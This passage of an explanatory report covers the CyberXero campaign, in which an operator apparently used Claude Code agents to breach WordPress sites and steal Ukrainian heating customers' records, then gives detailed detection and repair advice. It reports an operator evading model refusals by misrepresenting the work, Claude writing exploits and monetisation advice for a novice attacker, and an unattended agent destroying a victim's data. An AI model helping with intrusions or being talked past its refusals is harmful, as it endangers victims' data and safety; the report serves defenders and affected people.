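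| Sale | CyberXero had infrastructure for making money. | Did it sell anything, and did AI help? |

Ordinary scripts barely appear in the table because "automated" can mean either a script or an AI agent. A script would have been enough for most sites in a bulk attack, and for planting the web shells. Agents are more likely to have been useful afterwards on individual sites, where an unexpected error may require a step that a script's author hadn't planned for.

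The security company Trend Micro found this kind of division in another campaign, which it calls SHADOW-AETHER-040. The attackers used vulnerability scanners to find weak servers and planted web shells on them. They then told an agent running on Claude to use the web shells to install more backdoors and hidden connections. CyberXero may have worked similarly. A web shell works entirely through text, which suits a language model, so the 32 web shells would have been natural starting points for the post-exploitation agents.

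In Ukraine, the operator may have worked by hand because the agents could not continue on their own. Deepwatch's *Active Exploitation, AI-Orchestrated Attacks, RCE, Session Hijacking* describes a Chinese-speaking attacker known as knaithe, who used an AI agent to study targets and list their weaknesses. Login requirements stopped the agent when it tried to break in by itself, and the attacker then continued manually with the information the agent had gathered. The Hacker News describes the Ukrainian campaign as deep reconnaissance and manual exploitation, which would fit this pattern, since reconnaissance was one of the Claude Code agents' tasks.

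The least clear stage is the copying of the 628,000 records, which matters most to the Ukrainian victims. Post-exploitation can include copying data, so CyberXero may have had agents set up for exfiltration, but that doesn't establish that an agent copied these records. Once an intruder can reach a database, exporting a customer table may take only one command, which a person could easily have typed.

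The model refused some requests, and the operator got past the refusals by misrepresenting the work.

### Whether 51 agents stole the records

SOCRadar, as quoted by The Hacker News, calls the Ukrainian campaign "curated, manual". This means that someone chose the targets individually and that a person carried out the break-ins, or at least directed them closely. Paganini's headline, by contrast, attributes the theft to 51 AI agents.

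Paganini's summary is more cautious than the headline and describes the agents as supporting cyberattacks. SOCRadar's title calls CyberXero an "AI-augmented" broker, which also suggests a criminal with AI help. SOCRadar had published *Agentic Ransomware: From Human-Operated to AI-Operated Attacks* three weeks earlier, so it could have used a stronger term if it thought AI was running the operation.

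SOCRadar does attribute thefts to AI agents when it thinks the evidence supports this. ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026) summarizes a SOCRadar report from 30 November about thefts from three payment processors. SOCRadar had the agents' logs and the stolen files, but it concluded with only medium confidence that agents had extracted the card data, so the headline overstates the certainty of the finding, as also happened with CyberXero.

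Some points favour Paganini's headline. An operator who gives Claude Code one instruction at a time and reads each result is working manually in one sense, but the model may be choosing every command. The global campaign may also have hit one of the four Ukrainian organizations because its website was vulnerable, and a theft there could have been more automated.

Some of the agents may therefore have helped with the Ukrainian thefts, but AI's part in them is unknown. The safer description is that CyberXero used AI agents in its attacks and stole more than 628,000 records. It would be wrong to cite the case as a theft that 51 agents carried out by themselves.

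### What the number 51 measures

In Claude Code, a specialized agent can be little more than a text file. The file names the agent, specifies when to use it, contains its instructions, and can limit which tools it may use. A user can write such a file in a few minutes, have Claude write it, or download a collection someone else made. Creating fifty-one agents could therefore have taken months of refinement or a single download.

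The number of agents doesn't measure autonomy either, because an operator can approve every command from 51 agents or let one agent work unsupervised. The number of actions the agents took per instruction from the operator would be a more useful measure.

TechRadar's *Hackers use Claude and ChatGPT in a significant evolution in offensive capability* gives figures on how Claude Code and the attacker divided the work in a breach of government agencies in Mexico. Claude Code generated and ran about 75% of the commands executed remotely on the victims' systems. The attacker wrote more than 1,000 prompts between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, or roughly 20 a day. So even when AI issues most of the commands, a person may be directing it many times a day.

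The attacker in Mexico also used an OpenAI model to turn data from hacked servers into 2,597 structured reports on 305 internal servers. Few people would have the patience to do that by hand. An access broker could use the same approach to decide which of several hundred hacked sites were worth selling separately, though there is no sign so far that CyberXero did.

### A novice who breached 14 companies

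In *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* (June 2026), the security research group OALABS Research describes a case that shows how much technical skill Claude can supply. An attacker had broken into a server and was using it to launch other attacks. Before cleaning the server, its owner copied the attacker's working folder and gave it to OALABS. The attacker had been running Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, on that server, so the folder held full logs of more than 1,000 sessions. Other files in it documented breaches of at least 14 companies.

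The attacker used Claude for nearly all of the AI work and Codex only a little. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that the attacker's instructions were often vague, such as "recon this". Claude researched a company's internet-facing services, identified possible flaws, wrote code to exploit them, checked that it had access and collected data. After each success, it wrote a report on the break-in with an estimate of the data's value.

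The attacker was careless as well as inexperienced. He asked Claude to help edit his CV, which contained his full name and education history, and later confirmed his home IP address to it. The copy of Claude Code he used came from a software developer whose server had been hacked.

Claude blocked nine requests across all the sessions and Codex blocked one. Most of these came when the attacker was trying to work out how to make money from the stolen data. Claude eventually gave him a list of options, but OALABS found nothing in the logs to confirm that he earned anything. AI seems to have helped him much more with breaking in than with profiting from what he stole.

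The models were Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, which OALABS Research described as at least a generation behind the best available at the time. OALABS thought less restrictive models could probably do the same work. So the case probably understates what a beginner could do with the tools available when CyberXero was active. But it doesn't show how often beginners fail, because OALABS studied one attacker who had already succeeded several times.

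### Card thefts at about $25 per company

Gambit Security's case from September 2026 involved much less human work per victim. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) describes an operator who attacked online retailers with three open-source agent systems that ran almost entirely unattended. According to PCWPlus' Hungarian article on the case, *600 ezer bankkártya adatait lophatták el AI-ügynökök segítségével*, Strix looked for flaws, Cairn exploited them, and Hermes directed the operation and also took part in attacks.

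Press accounts differ on which models CyberXero used. *AI agents stole 600,000 credit card records for $25 a scan* (Constantin, 2026) names Claude, DeepSeek and GLM, while InternetUA names DeepSeek, Kimi and Claude Opus 4.6. Both include Claude, but it isn't clear how much of the work Claude did.

Between 10 and 15 September, the operator started 105 attack projects. InternetUA puts the number of companies attacked at up to 100, and at least 27 were compromised to some degree. Gaining access usually took less than a day and often only a few hours. The more than 600,000 card records came from just two companies.

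The AI cost about $25 per company on average. At that rate, attacking 100 companies would cost about $2,500, or a little over $90 for each of the 27 that the operator got into. These amounts may not include the cost of servers and other preparation.

Leaving the agents unattended also caused damage that an ordinary thief might have avoided. In at least one case, an agent's cleanup routine destroyed the victim's data. Such an accident at a heating company could do more harm than the theft, so a utility that finds an AI-assisted intruder should check its backups even if the intruder seems to want only customer records.

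Sela based the findings on stolen data and tools from the operator's server, card-stealing code that Gambit found on live websites, and logs that included the AI's claims. The stolen data and the code on live websites make this attack better documented than most reported AI-run attacks.

CyberXero's global campaign looks more like this case than like the novice's, because it also attacked many sites with little attention to each one. In the Ukrainian campaign, a person worked closely on a few targets, as the novice did, but seems to have known more than the novice about how to attack them.

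### The case that AI changed what CyberXero could do

CyberXero ran a global campaign and a campaign against Ukrainian energy companies at the same time. One person could have run both, spending most of the day on the Ukrainian companies, if Claude Code agents handled the scanning, read the results and fixed whatever failed. A few years ago, two simultaneous campaigns would have suggested a team.

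Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) supports this argument. It describes a hacktivist, several financially motivated individuals and a state spy, each of whom ran campaigns against multiple victims. The report says these campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, and concludes that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation. On that view, CyberXero's complicated infrastructure doesn't show that the operator was an expert or had colleagues. Anthropic sells the models it describes, so it may have an interest in making them sound powerful, but it also has an obvious interest in playing down their use in crime.

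There is little sign that other attackers were using the Support Board flaw, so CyberXero may not have had ready-made attack code to copy. The novice in the OALABS case had Claude write attack code for known flaws. If Claude did the same for CyberXero, it may have let the operator into sites they could not have entered alone.

AI can also make attacks cheaper. Fortune's *AI has made hacking cheap that changes everything for business* (2026) reports tests by the security companies Wiz and Irregular in which AI agents completed difficult hacking challenges for less than $50 in AI costs. People would typically have charged close to $100,000 for the same tasks. Criminals don't pay consultants' rates, and a test challenge is simpler than a real company's systems, so the real saving is probably much smaller, though still large enough to matter when the targets are small businesses.

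### The case that AI only made known methods faster

None of the methods reported so far was new, and the flaws named in the global campaign already had fixes. The theft of the Ukrainian records, the most serious known result, appears to have been part of the campaign in which SOCRadar emphasizes human work.

The operator also seems to have been experienced. Someone chose Cobalt Strike, set up separate servers for malicious files, and prepared a way to make money. Claude could have suggested all of this, but an experienced broker would do the same without AI. Such a broker gains less from Claude's technical knowledge than a beginner does, and mainly saves time.

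The time saved may be fairly modest. eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* describes a group that used Cursor, an AI programming tool, to scan networks, seek higher privileges and attempt break-ins. Many commands failed at first, and the hackers had to refine their instructions. Sela, who wrote Gambit's report on the card thefts, told Reuters that AI had probably made this group "30, 40, 50 percent faster". Even at 50% faster, three days of work would still take two.

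Sela's two cases suggest that the effect of AI depends heavily on how an attacker uses it. A group that asks for help with one command after another saves some time, while an operator who builds a system that needs almost no attention can attack dozens of companies in a week. CyberXero had the tools for the second approach, but having 51 agents doesn't show that they needed as little attention.

On the public evidence, it is more likely that AI mainly sped up CyberXero's work than that it gave the operator new abilities. That fits the old methods, the operator's apparent experience and the manual campaign in Ukraine. The argument for new abilities relies mostly on what AI did for other attackers. But those attackers used similar tools in the same year, so the session logs could easily change this conclusion.

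### What the session logs could settle

Researchers increasingly learn how criminals use AI from logs the criminals leave behind. Cisco Talos has collected many of these logs from computers running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor or Gemini. Based on that research, Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that hackers of all skill levels use AI to develop attacks and find flaws, and that they mostly use closed models, which are available only through the company that provides them.

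If the session logs in CyberXero's folder are complete enough, they could answer several questions:

- **How detailed were the operator's instructions?** An operator who names the flaw and lists the steps is supplying the expertise. One who asks for "a way in" is getting it from Claude.
- **Who solved the problems?** The moments after a failed attempt are the most revealing, because either the operator or the agent had to come up with the next idea.
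- **Where did the Support Board attack code come from?** Claude may have written it during a session, or the operator may have pasted in code that already worked.
- **Did an agent copy the Ukrainian data?** If so, the command should be in the session.
- **How many of the 51 agents did any work?** The logs could also show how long each one continued between instructions.

The logs could also make AI's role seem larger than it was, because they contain only the work that the operator did through AI and would omit anything typed directly into a terminal. SOCRadar would need to compare them with the workstation's command history, and preferably with the victims' server logs. If the Ukrainian data left a server while no agent was active, a person or a script probably took it.

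The best way to test the speed-up would be to compare this theft with attacks the same operator carried out before using Claude Code. Someone would first have to connect CyberXero to an earlier operation, perhaps through a reused server, password or piece of code.

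## What was taken from the Ukrainian organizations, and what it means for those affected

About 90% of the stolen Ukrainian records seem to have come from one company, the heating provider in Kharkiv. The most detailed public breakdown of SOCRadar's findings is in an article by Дунаев (2026), *Утечка данных 628 тысяч украинцев* ("Data leak of 628,000 Ukrainians"):

| Organization | What CyberXero took | Entries |
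|---|---|---|
| Heating provider in Kharkiv | Customer records with personal data, home addresses and account numbers | 564,073 |
| The same provider | Login logs with dates and IP addresses | 213,340 |
| Three other Ukrainian organizations | Not reported | About 64,000 together, by subtraction |

SOCRadar has not named any of the four organizations, and the press accounts don't give the sectors of the other three either. CyberXero concentrated on energy and utilities in Ukraine, so some of the three may be in those sectors, but one could equally be a shop or a public body with a vulnerable website.

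Пушкар, who also relies on SOCRadar, gives the same figure of 564,000 heating customers. This is plausible for Kharkiv, which had about 1.4 million residents before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. It works out at one account for every two and a half people, roughly what a provider serving most of the city's households would have.

The two figures for the heating provider add up to 777,413, which is more than the 628,000 reported for all four organizations, so the reported total can't include both in full. It probably covers the customer records but not the login logs, since the customer records fit within it and leave about 64,000 for the other three organizations combined. If so, CyberXero took more than 841,000 entries altogether, and the reported total understates what was stolen.

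### Records, accounts and people

The stolen records probably name fewer than 628,000 different people. A heating account usually belongs to a home and is in one person's name, so someone who owns two flats may appear twice. The same person may also be a customer of more than one of the four organizations. A database that has been in use for years may include closed accounts, businesses, and people who have died or moved away.

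But the theft may affect more people than those named in the stolen records. A family of four typically has one heating account, but all four live at the address on it, and a fraudster who calls about the bill may reach any of them. So neither 628,000 nor a smaller count of names is a good estimate of how many people the theft could harm.

The number of login entries also doesn't reliably show how many people are in the data, because a customer who checks a bill every month would produce 12 entries a year. It isn't clear whether the logs record customers using their online accounts or employees using the company's systems. If they record customers, someone who can match the logs to the accounts may be able to tell which customers have left Kharkiv or gone abroad, because an IP address usually shows the internet provider and an approximate location.

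None of the accounts mentions stolen passwords or card numbers from the heating provider. But Дунаев lists "personal data" without specifying what it includes, so the records may contain phone numbers, email addresses or other unreported details.

### The energy companies that CyberXero studied

SOCRadar found that CyberXero also did reconnaissance on seven other Ukrainian energy and utility companies, with no confirmed break-in at any of them. According to Дунаев, SOCRadar describes one as the national operator of the power system and another as the country's largest private energy group. Some Ukrainian outlets have taken these to be Ukrenergo and DTEK. The descriptions fit, and only one company runs Ukraine's national grid, but neither company had confirmed the identification when Дунаев wrote.

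Reconnaissance can mean reading a company's website, listing its public servers or testing them for known flaws. Large energy companies face this constantly. DTEK's customers have no reason so far to think that their details are among the 628,000 records.

The seven companies should still search their logs for CyberXero's known server address, and any others SOCRadar is willing to share, because the exposed files might not show every break-in.

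The "sensitive data from energy infrastructure" in Paganini's summary could be a heating provider's customer database rather than plans of the power grid, since a heating provider is also energy infrastructure.

### No sign of access to heat or power controls

The known thefts are of data about people. No public account shows that CyberXero reached the systems that control heating or electricity.

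A heating company runs at least two kinds of computer system. Its billing department keeps a customer database, and customers may be able to see part of it through a website. Separate industrial equipment controls the boilers, pumps and valves. A careful company keeps the two apart so that someone who breaks into the website can't reach the boilers, but they are often connected in some way, for example to bring in meter readings.

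The data from Kharkiv included both customer records and login logs, which suggests that CyberXero got into the provider's customer website or the database behind it. Such a site would normally store both, and an intruder could copy them without going any further into the company's network. This is only an inference, and CyberXero had Cobalt Strike, which is useful for moving from one office computer to another. The provider would need to examine its own network to rule out wider access.

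An attack on heating controls is a realistic danger in Ukraine. In January 2024, attackers tampered with the controllers of a heating company in Lviv, and more than 600 apartment buildings lost heat for nearly two days, according to the industrial security company Dragos. No comparable attack in Kharkiv has been linked to CyberXero.

An attack that only affects a website can still cause trouble during a war. *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes an attack, reported on 2 December, on DTEK Kyiv Electricity Networks, which distributes power in the capital. A pro-Russian group called Matryoshka 424 replaced the homepage with a propaganda image, and the site went offline. Residents rely on the site during long power cuts, so they lost a source of information they needed, though there was no report that the attack itself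 had cut anyone's electricity. The company had not said whether the attackers reached customer data. The attack has no known link to CyberXero.

### Fraud is the most likely harm

So far, nobody has publicly reported fraud, threats or other harm to a person from the stolen records. Дунаев wrote that, as of 13 October, researchers had found no sign of anyone selling or publishing them. This is only partly reassuring, because someone could have copied the data from the open folder without advertising or selling it.

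Any harm beyond the theft is therefore only a possibility, and fraud is the most likely. A caller claiming to be from the heating company can give the customer's name, address and account number, report a debt, an overpayment or a coming disconnection, and then ask for a card number or a code texted by the bank. The account number makes the call convincing because most people assume that only the company knows it. SOCRadar's report came out in early October, shortly before the heating season normally begins, when customers would expect to hear about their bills.

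The fields known to be in the Kharkiv data, such as names, addresses and heating account numbers, are not enough to take money directly. A fraudster still needs the customer to hand something over, such as a code, or to pay into the wrong account. This makes warning customers unusually effective, because a customer who refuses to give out codes over the phone is safe from most of these schemes, however much the caller knows.

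If the records include no phone numbers, a fraudster would have to find them in another leaked database by matching names and addresses. A fraudster could also post a fake bill with the right name and account number but different payment details. Paper bills may therefore deserve more suspicion than usual, although there is no report of anyone doing this with the stolen data.

Attackers already impersonate energy companies in Ukraine. *Російські хакери атакували держустанови* ("Russian hackers attacked state institutions"; Ukrinform, 2026) describes a wave of emails that CERT-UA, the national team that responds to cyberattacks, first saw on 29 October 2026. The senders posed as an accountant at DTEK Energo and wrote about unpaid electricity bills. According to InternetUA, a link in an attached PDF led to a file that installed LiteManager, a program for controlling a computer remotely. LiteManager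 started automatically with the computer, so the attackers could return whenever they liked.

That case shows the method in use, but it didn't result from CyberXero's theft. CERT-UA attributes the emails to a different group, UAC-0050, which sent them to government offices rather than households. The group doesn't seem to have needed customer data, since it sent the messages in bulk. A message with the recipient's real account number would be harder to dismiss.

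### Home addresses in a city under attack

According to Дунаев, SOCRadar separately warned that the combination of names and home addresses in the Kharkiv data creates risks to particular people as well as to their money.

Kharkiv is close to the front, and Russia attacks it regularly. A notice by the Kharkiv regional military administration describes one strike with three guided bombs, which hit an industrial area and landed beside an apartment block. A stolen customer list adds little to the danger from bombing, because anyone can find apartment buildings on a map, and an attacker doesn't need to know who lives in each flat to hit a whole block.

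The list is more useful to someone looking for one person, who could find the home of a soldier, a local official, a journalist or one of their relatives with a single search by name. A hostile intelligence service could then watch or threaten that person, or pressure the family. If Russian forces occupied more of the region, the names and addresses could also help them find people to detain. There is no evidence that anyone has tried to use the data in these ways or that a Russian agency has it.

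There is evidence that Russia-aligned spies want information held by local civilian bodies. *Russia-linked cyber spies target Ukraine's war crimes investigations, military aid routes* (Antoniuk, 2026) covers research by the security company ESET on a group called Gorbag. About a quarter of its known targets were local government bodies, mostly city councils near the front line, which often collect information about damage from Russian strikes. Another quarter were police, prosecutors and courts. This makes it more plausible that an intelligence service would value a utility's customer records, even though the thief wanted money. However, Gorbag was after documents and passwords, so the research doesn't show an interest in heating accounts.

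Most people in the database are more likely to be targeted by phone scammers than by spies. For the small number whose work or family makes them a target, the address may be the most damaging thing CyberXero took, and they can't change it without moving.

### Responses in Ukraine

The Ukrainian technology outlets DOU and dev.ua covered SOCRadar's report on 12 October. A day later, neither the affected companies nor Ukraine's cybersecurity agencies had commented publicly, according to Дунаев. No later public statement by the victims, CERT-UA, the state cybersecurity service or the police is known. They may have made one that received little attention, opened an investigation without announcing it, or written to customers directly.

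The authorities do publicize some attacks quickly. Their warning about the fake DTEK emails was in the news a day after the first wave. Such a warning helps the people who are about to receive the emails and does DTEK little harm, but a statement about a breached utility may embarrass the company and show other attackers where to look.

A company can also stay silent more easily about a copied database than about a defaced website, because copying leaves the original in place and customers notice nothing. DTEK Kyiv Electricity Networks confirmed the attack on its website, but it could hardly have denied it while a hacking group's banner was on the homepage.

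SOCRadar did not name the four organizations. This protects them, since they may still have unfixed weaknesses, but it also makes it harder for people to find out whether their records were stolen. Heating customers in Kharkiv can guess that the report concerns them, but the people in the remaining 64,000 or so records can't tell whether they are affected, and depend entirely on the other three organizations to inform them. It is not publicly known whether SOCRadar told those organizations before it published.

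### What an affected organization must do

Ukraine's main data-protection statute, the Law on Personal Data Protection of 2010 (No. 2297-VI), requires organizations that hold personal data to protect it from unlawful access. The parliament's Commissioner for Human Rights, usually called the ombudsman, supervises compliance and can inspect organizations and order them to correct violations.

In 2025, Ukrainian law had no general rule requiring an organization to report a breach to the ombudsman or tell the people affected. The European Union's data-protection regulation normally gives an organization 72 hours to notify the regulator. Bill No. 8153, which would bring Ukrainian law closer to the European rules and add a duty to report breaches, passed its first reading in November 2024. Each of the four organizations should get legal advice on whether parliament has since changed the law and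 which rules applied at the time of the theft.

Energy and heating companies may have further duties because the public depends on them. Whether a company must report an incident to the state may depend on how the state has classified its systems. A company that suspects a break-in can contact CERT-UA either way, and it would be sensible to do so before cleaning the affected machines, because cleaning can destroy evidence.

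Closing the hole the attackers used is the most urgent technical job. The State Service of Special Communications and Information Protection of Ukraine, which includes CERT-UA, says in its report on the first half of 2025 that attackers try to return to systems they have broken into before, and sometimes succeed because the victim never fully fixed the original cause. It also found that more attackers tried to keep their access in that period, whereas many in the second half of 2024 stole what they could and left, a tactic the service calls "Steal & Go".

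A heating provider shouldn't assume that CyberXero left once it had the customer database, especially if CyberXero hoped to sell the access. The provider needs to establish how the intruder got in, look for hidden accounts and planted files, and replace every password and access token stored on the affected systems. It could also ask SOCRadar for a sample of the stolen records to help work out roughly when CyberXero copied them and which customers to contact.

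Telling customers about the theft is worthwhile even if the law doesn't require it. This kind of fraud depends on customers believing that a caller who knows their account number must be from the company, and the provider can correct that belief with a few sentences on the next bill. A clear warning would also cost less than issuing new account numbers and would probably do more good. New numbers would make the stolen ones less useful, but changing more than half a million of them during the heating season could cause payment errors and confusion that fraudsters would exploit.

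### What an affected person can do

Heating customers in Kharkiv have the most reason to be careful, including those who have left the city but still have an account there. Дунаев gives advice that fits the data CyberXero took:

1. Never give a card number or a code from a text message to someone who calls, even if the caller knows your address and account number.
2. If someone contacts you about a debt, a refund or a disconnection, hang up and call the number on an official bill or on the company's website.
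3. Pay through the channel you normally use, such as your bank or the company's official site, and ignore payment links in messages.
4. Change the password for your online utility account, especially if you use the same one for email or banking.

The first two matter most. Changing the password is a precaution, as there is no report that CyberXero took customers' passwords from the heating provider, but it takes only a few minutes. It also helps to share this advice with everyone in the household, since whoever answers the phone may not pay the bill or read the news.

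Anyone who has given card details to a suspicious caller should immediately call the bank at the number on the back of the card and have the card blocked. The cyber police accept fraud reports through their website or by phone at 102. A report is useful even if no money was taken, particularly if the caller knew the heating account number. Several such reports from Kharkiv would be the first public sign that someone is using the stolen data.

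Under the 2010 law, people can also ask an organization whether it holds data about them and what that data is. The organization normally has 30 days to answer. A customer who suspects a leak can ask the heating provider which details it stored, and would learn whether a phone number or an identity document was in the same database as the address. If the provider doesn't reply, the customer can complain to the ombudsman.

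People who face a personal threat because of their work, such as soldiers, investigators and officials, should also tell their employer's security staff if their home address may be in the data. The security staff can judge whether the risk justifies protection or a move.

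## How to check and repair a WordPress site after this campaign

Nobody appears to have published a list of the 429 sites, so owners have to find out for themselves whether CyberXero got into theirs. The first step is to download the server's access logs, which record every request to the site. Many hosting companies delete these logs after a few weeks, so waiting may mean losing evidence.

### Was the site exposed?

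These are the versions to check:

| Software | First version that fixes the flaws CyberXero used | Version to run now |
|---|---|---|
| WordPress 7.0 | 7.0.2 | 7.1.5 or newer |
| WordPress 6.9 | 6.9.5 | 7.1.5 or newer |
| WordPress 6.8 | 6.8.6 | 7.1.5 or newer |
| Support Board | 3.7.8 | 3.8.9 or newer |

The fixed versions come from the release notes that WordPress (2026) published on 17 July and from INCIBE's advisory on Support Board. They are no longer enough, because WordPress fixed another critical flaw on 22 September and several more in version 7.1.5 on 18 November. Version 7.2 was still a test release on 1 December, so it wasn't suitable for a live site.

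Koudal recommends Support Board 3.7.8 or newer, but only 3.8.9 fixes the more serious flaw from June, which Wordfence describes in *Support Board < 3.8.9* (2026).

Owners should also ask their host whether it has patched PHP, the language WordPress is written in. Koudal warns of two critical PHP flaws from October that no WordPress update can fix. The repaired versions are 8.5.12, 8.4.27, 8.3.36 and 8.2.35, though some hosts add the fix without changing the version number. CyberXero isn't reported to have used these flaws.

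The owner also needs to know when the site was updated, because its current version doesn't show whether it was vulnerable in July. WordPress normally sends an email after updating itself, and the host's records or an old backup may also help. Even a short delay matters because Wordfence saw the first probing at 23:29 UTC on 17 July, the day the fix was released, and the first clear SQL injection attempt 13 minutes later.

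Some sites that updated late were protected anyway. *Important Security Update* (2026), a post on WordPress co-founder Matt Mullenweg's blog, ma.tt, says that hosts and content delivery networks shielded the vast majority of sites before the updates went out. Site owners can ask their host whether it did this and from what date. If it did, a break-in through wp2shell is less likely, but attackers could still have got in through Support Board or by guessing a password.

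If the version number hasn't changed after an update, the update has failed. Searchlight Cyber's public checker can test whether a site is still vulnerable to wp2shell, but it doesn't detect earlier break-ins.

### Looking for an intruder

According to Koudal's summary of SOCRadar's findings, CyberXero leaves behind an administrator account named "wp2_" followed by eight random characters, and a web shell installed as an active plugin. Owners can check for both in the admin panel in a few minutes. They can also search their logs for 46.21.250.135, which The Hacker News published as the exposed server's address.

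A match is a good reason to treat the site as hacked, although an address in the log may mean only that someone scanned the site. The "wp2_" name also looks script-generated, so another attacker with the same script could have left it.

A site with none of these signs may still have been compromised. If CyberXero guessed the owner's password, it could log in without creating an account, and it apparently planted no web shell on most of the sites it entered. It also had a separate scanner, so its scans may have come from a different address. Other criminals also targeted the same sites. SOCRadar's *How WP-SHELLSTORM Exposed 1.4M WordPress Sites* (2026) describes a Chinese-linked group that sold access through web shells, and the advisory published by the University of Toronto mentions a web shell disguised as a plugin called "CMSmap".

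The owner therefore needs to look more widely.

**Administrators.** An administrator account may be hidden from the Users screen. Patchstack's *Four ways back in* describes a separate campaign that does this, and *Hidden WordPress Admin Account* (Dubey, 2026) advises checking the database directly. The malware described in IntelFusions' *WordPress malware hides its C2 on the Ethereum blockchain* (2026), a summary of Wordfence research, also subtracts one from the user count on the screen. An administrator account that is in the database but not on the screen is almost certainly an intruder's.

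A developer or host can compare the site's WordPress and free plugin files with the official copies. For paid plugins, they need a fresh download from the maker to compare against. Program files in the uploads folder are suspicious, because that folder normally holds images and documents. Unfamiliar files are also suspicious in the "mu-plugins" folder, whose contents load automatically and can't be switched off from the Plugins screen. Searching for known filenames or recent changes isn't enough, because Wordfence found the malware under more than 4,000 names, and the malware backdates its files.

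**Scheduled tasks.** WordPress keeps its own list of them and the server keeps another. An intruder can use either to restore deleted files.

**Payment pages.** A site owner can inspect the checkout in a private browser window, because malicious code may stay hidden from a logged-in administrator. Possible signs of tampering include card fields that the payment company didn't supply and scripts from unfamiliar domains. The code may be in the database rather than in a file. The owner should also confirm that the payout account still belongs to the shop.

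Wordfence advises checking the site's access logs for requests to "/wp-json/batch/v1" or "?rest_route=/batch/v1", the feature behind wp2shell. A request alone doesn't prove an attack, because WordPress's own editor can also use this feature and access logs usually omit the contents of a request. A request from a stranger followed by a login and a plugin upload is much stronger evidence.

### Why updating is not a repair

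Updating WordPress closes the flaw, but the web shell, the extra administrator account and the stolen password still work. Almost two months after the July fix, WP Security Ninja was still advising owners to check whether attackers had access, and warned that installing later WordPress releases did not replace that check. Wordfence advises treating any suspected use of wp2shell as a possible compromise of the whole site.

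### Saving the evidence

An owner who finds something suspicious should not delete it straight away. For example, deleting an unknown account also deletes its creation date, which may be the best clue to when the break-in happened.

The host should first block all outside access to the site. WordPress's maintenance mode may not be enough, because an intruder can often reach a web shell directly. The owner then needs a full copy of the files, database and logs, stored away from the server, with a note of who made it and when. It's better to check early that the copy opens on another computer and that the logs cover the suspected break-in, while the host may still have other backups or logs.

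### Cleaning or rebuilding

Cleaning means removing the malicious files and accounts and keeping the rest of the site. It is cheaper but works only if the owner finds everything malicious. *Cleaning 60+ WordPress Installs on a Fully-Infected WHM Server* (Dubey, 2026) describes a case in which rogue administrator accounts kept reappearing an hour after a file scan reported the site clean. The malware that IntelFusions describes keeps a copy of itself in the database and checks every hour whether its file needs restoring.

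If a site has a web shell or an unknown administrator account, rebuilding it is safer than cleaning it. Cleaning may be enough if the intruder only got into an account that couldn't install plugins or change the site's code.

To rebuild, the owner installs fresh copies of WordPress, the theme and the plugins, then restores the images and the database. A backup is known to be clean only if it is older than the earliest possible break-in, which may be well before the first visible sign. Even a clean backup will contain the old flaws, so the owner has to update it before putting it online.

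A shop that restores its July database will usually lose months of orders. It can keep the current database if someone checks it for hidden administrators, scheduled tasks, and code inside pages and settings. Other sites on the same hosting account need the same checks, because the malware in the Wordfence case looks for new sites to infect every three days. For the same reason, a clean scan an hour after the repair is weak evidence that it worked. If an unknown administrator or a deleted file reappears within the next few weeks, the repair has failed.

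### Replacing passwords and keys

The malware in the Wordfence case also records administrators' passwords as they log in. An owner who changes the WordPress password before rebuilding may hand the intruder the new one. This order avoids that:

1. On a computer that is free of malware, change the password of the email account that receives password resets, then those for the hosting and domain accounts. An intruder who can read the email can undo every later step.
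2. Cancel the keys for payment, email and remote-management services immediately, but put the new ones only on the rebuilt site. The Hacker News' *Attackers Abuse UpdraftCentral Keys to Plant Backdoors on WordPress Sites* (2026) shows what stolen remote-management keys can do.
3. During the rebuild, replace the database and file-transfer passwords. According to the advisory the University of Toronto published, attackers using wp2shell looked for database credentials and authentication keys.
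4. Replace WordPress's authentication keys, which are in its configuration file. This ends every login session, including the intruder's.
5. Change all administrator passwords, and delete any application passwords, which let other programs log in and survive a change of the main password.
6. Make customers choose new passwords if the intruder could have read the database.

Step 4 has failed if an old key still works or someone is still logged in afterward. Failed logins with an old password are also worth investigating. The State Service of Special Communications and Information Protection of Ukraine notes that returning attackers may be testing old credentials.

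### A hypothetical example: a shop that updated ten days late

Suppose a small Polish shop sells bicycle parts through a WordPress site. The owner installed version 7.0.2 on 27 July, ten days after the flaws became public. On 14 October the owner reads about CyberXero, opens the Users screen and finds an administrator whose name starts with "wp2_". The freelancer who built the site doesn't recognize the account.

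The owner leaves the account alone and calls the host, which blocks access to the site and copies the files and database. The host keeps logs for only 30 days, so those from July are gone. The database lists the account's creation date as 22 July. An active plugin that nobody remembers installing has files dated the same day, and the freelancer finds a web shell in it. The dates could be false, but they match and fall within the ten days when the site was vulnerable to wp2shell. The repair is the same whether the attacker was CyberXero or someone else.

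The shop's payment company takes card details on its own page. The owner checks the weekly backups and finds no added code at the checkout, so card theft looks unlikely. Code added and removed between two backups wouldn't show up, so the owner tells the payment company as well.

The backup from 12 July lacks three months of orders, so the owner has the freelancer check the current database, remove the account, and rebuild the site with that database and fresh software. The owner then replaces the passwords and keys.

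The database holds the names, addresses, orders and scrambled passwords of 3,100 customers, and the intruder could have read it for 12 weeks. There is no sign that anyone copied it, but the logs no longer exist. The size of the server's replies in those logs might have indicated whether the whole customer table left the site.

The owner reports the breach to the Polish data-protection authority within 72 hours of discovering it, before the rebuild is finished, and sends the missing details later. European rules require a company to tell the people affected when the risk to them is high. The owner could argue that it isn't, but writes to all 3,100 customers because some will have used the same password elsewhere and a fake email about a real order could fool many of them. The owner's message explains what the intruder could have read and since when, and asks customers to change any reused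 password and to distrust messages asking them to pay again.

A single unknown administrator account wouldn't always lead to this decision. If the freelancer had recognized the account as their own and its login history had looked normal, there would have been nothing to report.

### What would have helped most

Turning on automatic WordPress updates is probably the most important step, though any ranking is partly guesswork. Monthly updates would have been far too slow to protect a site from wp2shell.

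Site owners who use paid plugins such as Support Board should list the ones that don't update automatically and check them for updates on a regular schedule. They should also delete plugins they no longer use, because a deactivated plugin's files stay on the server.

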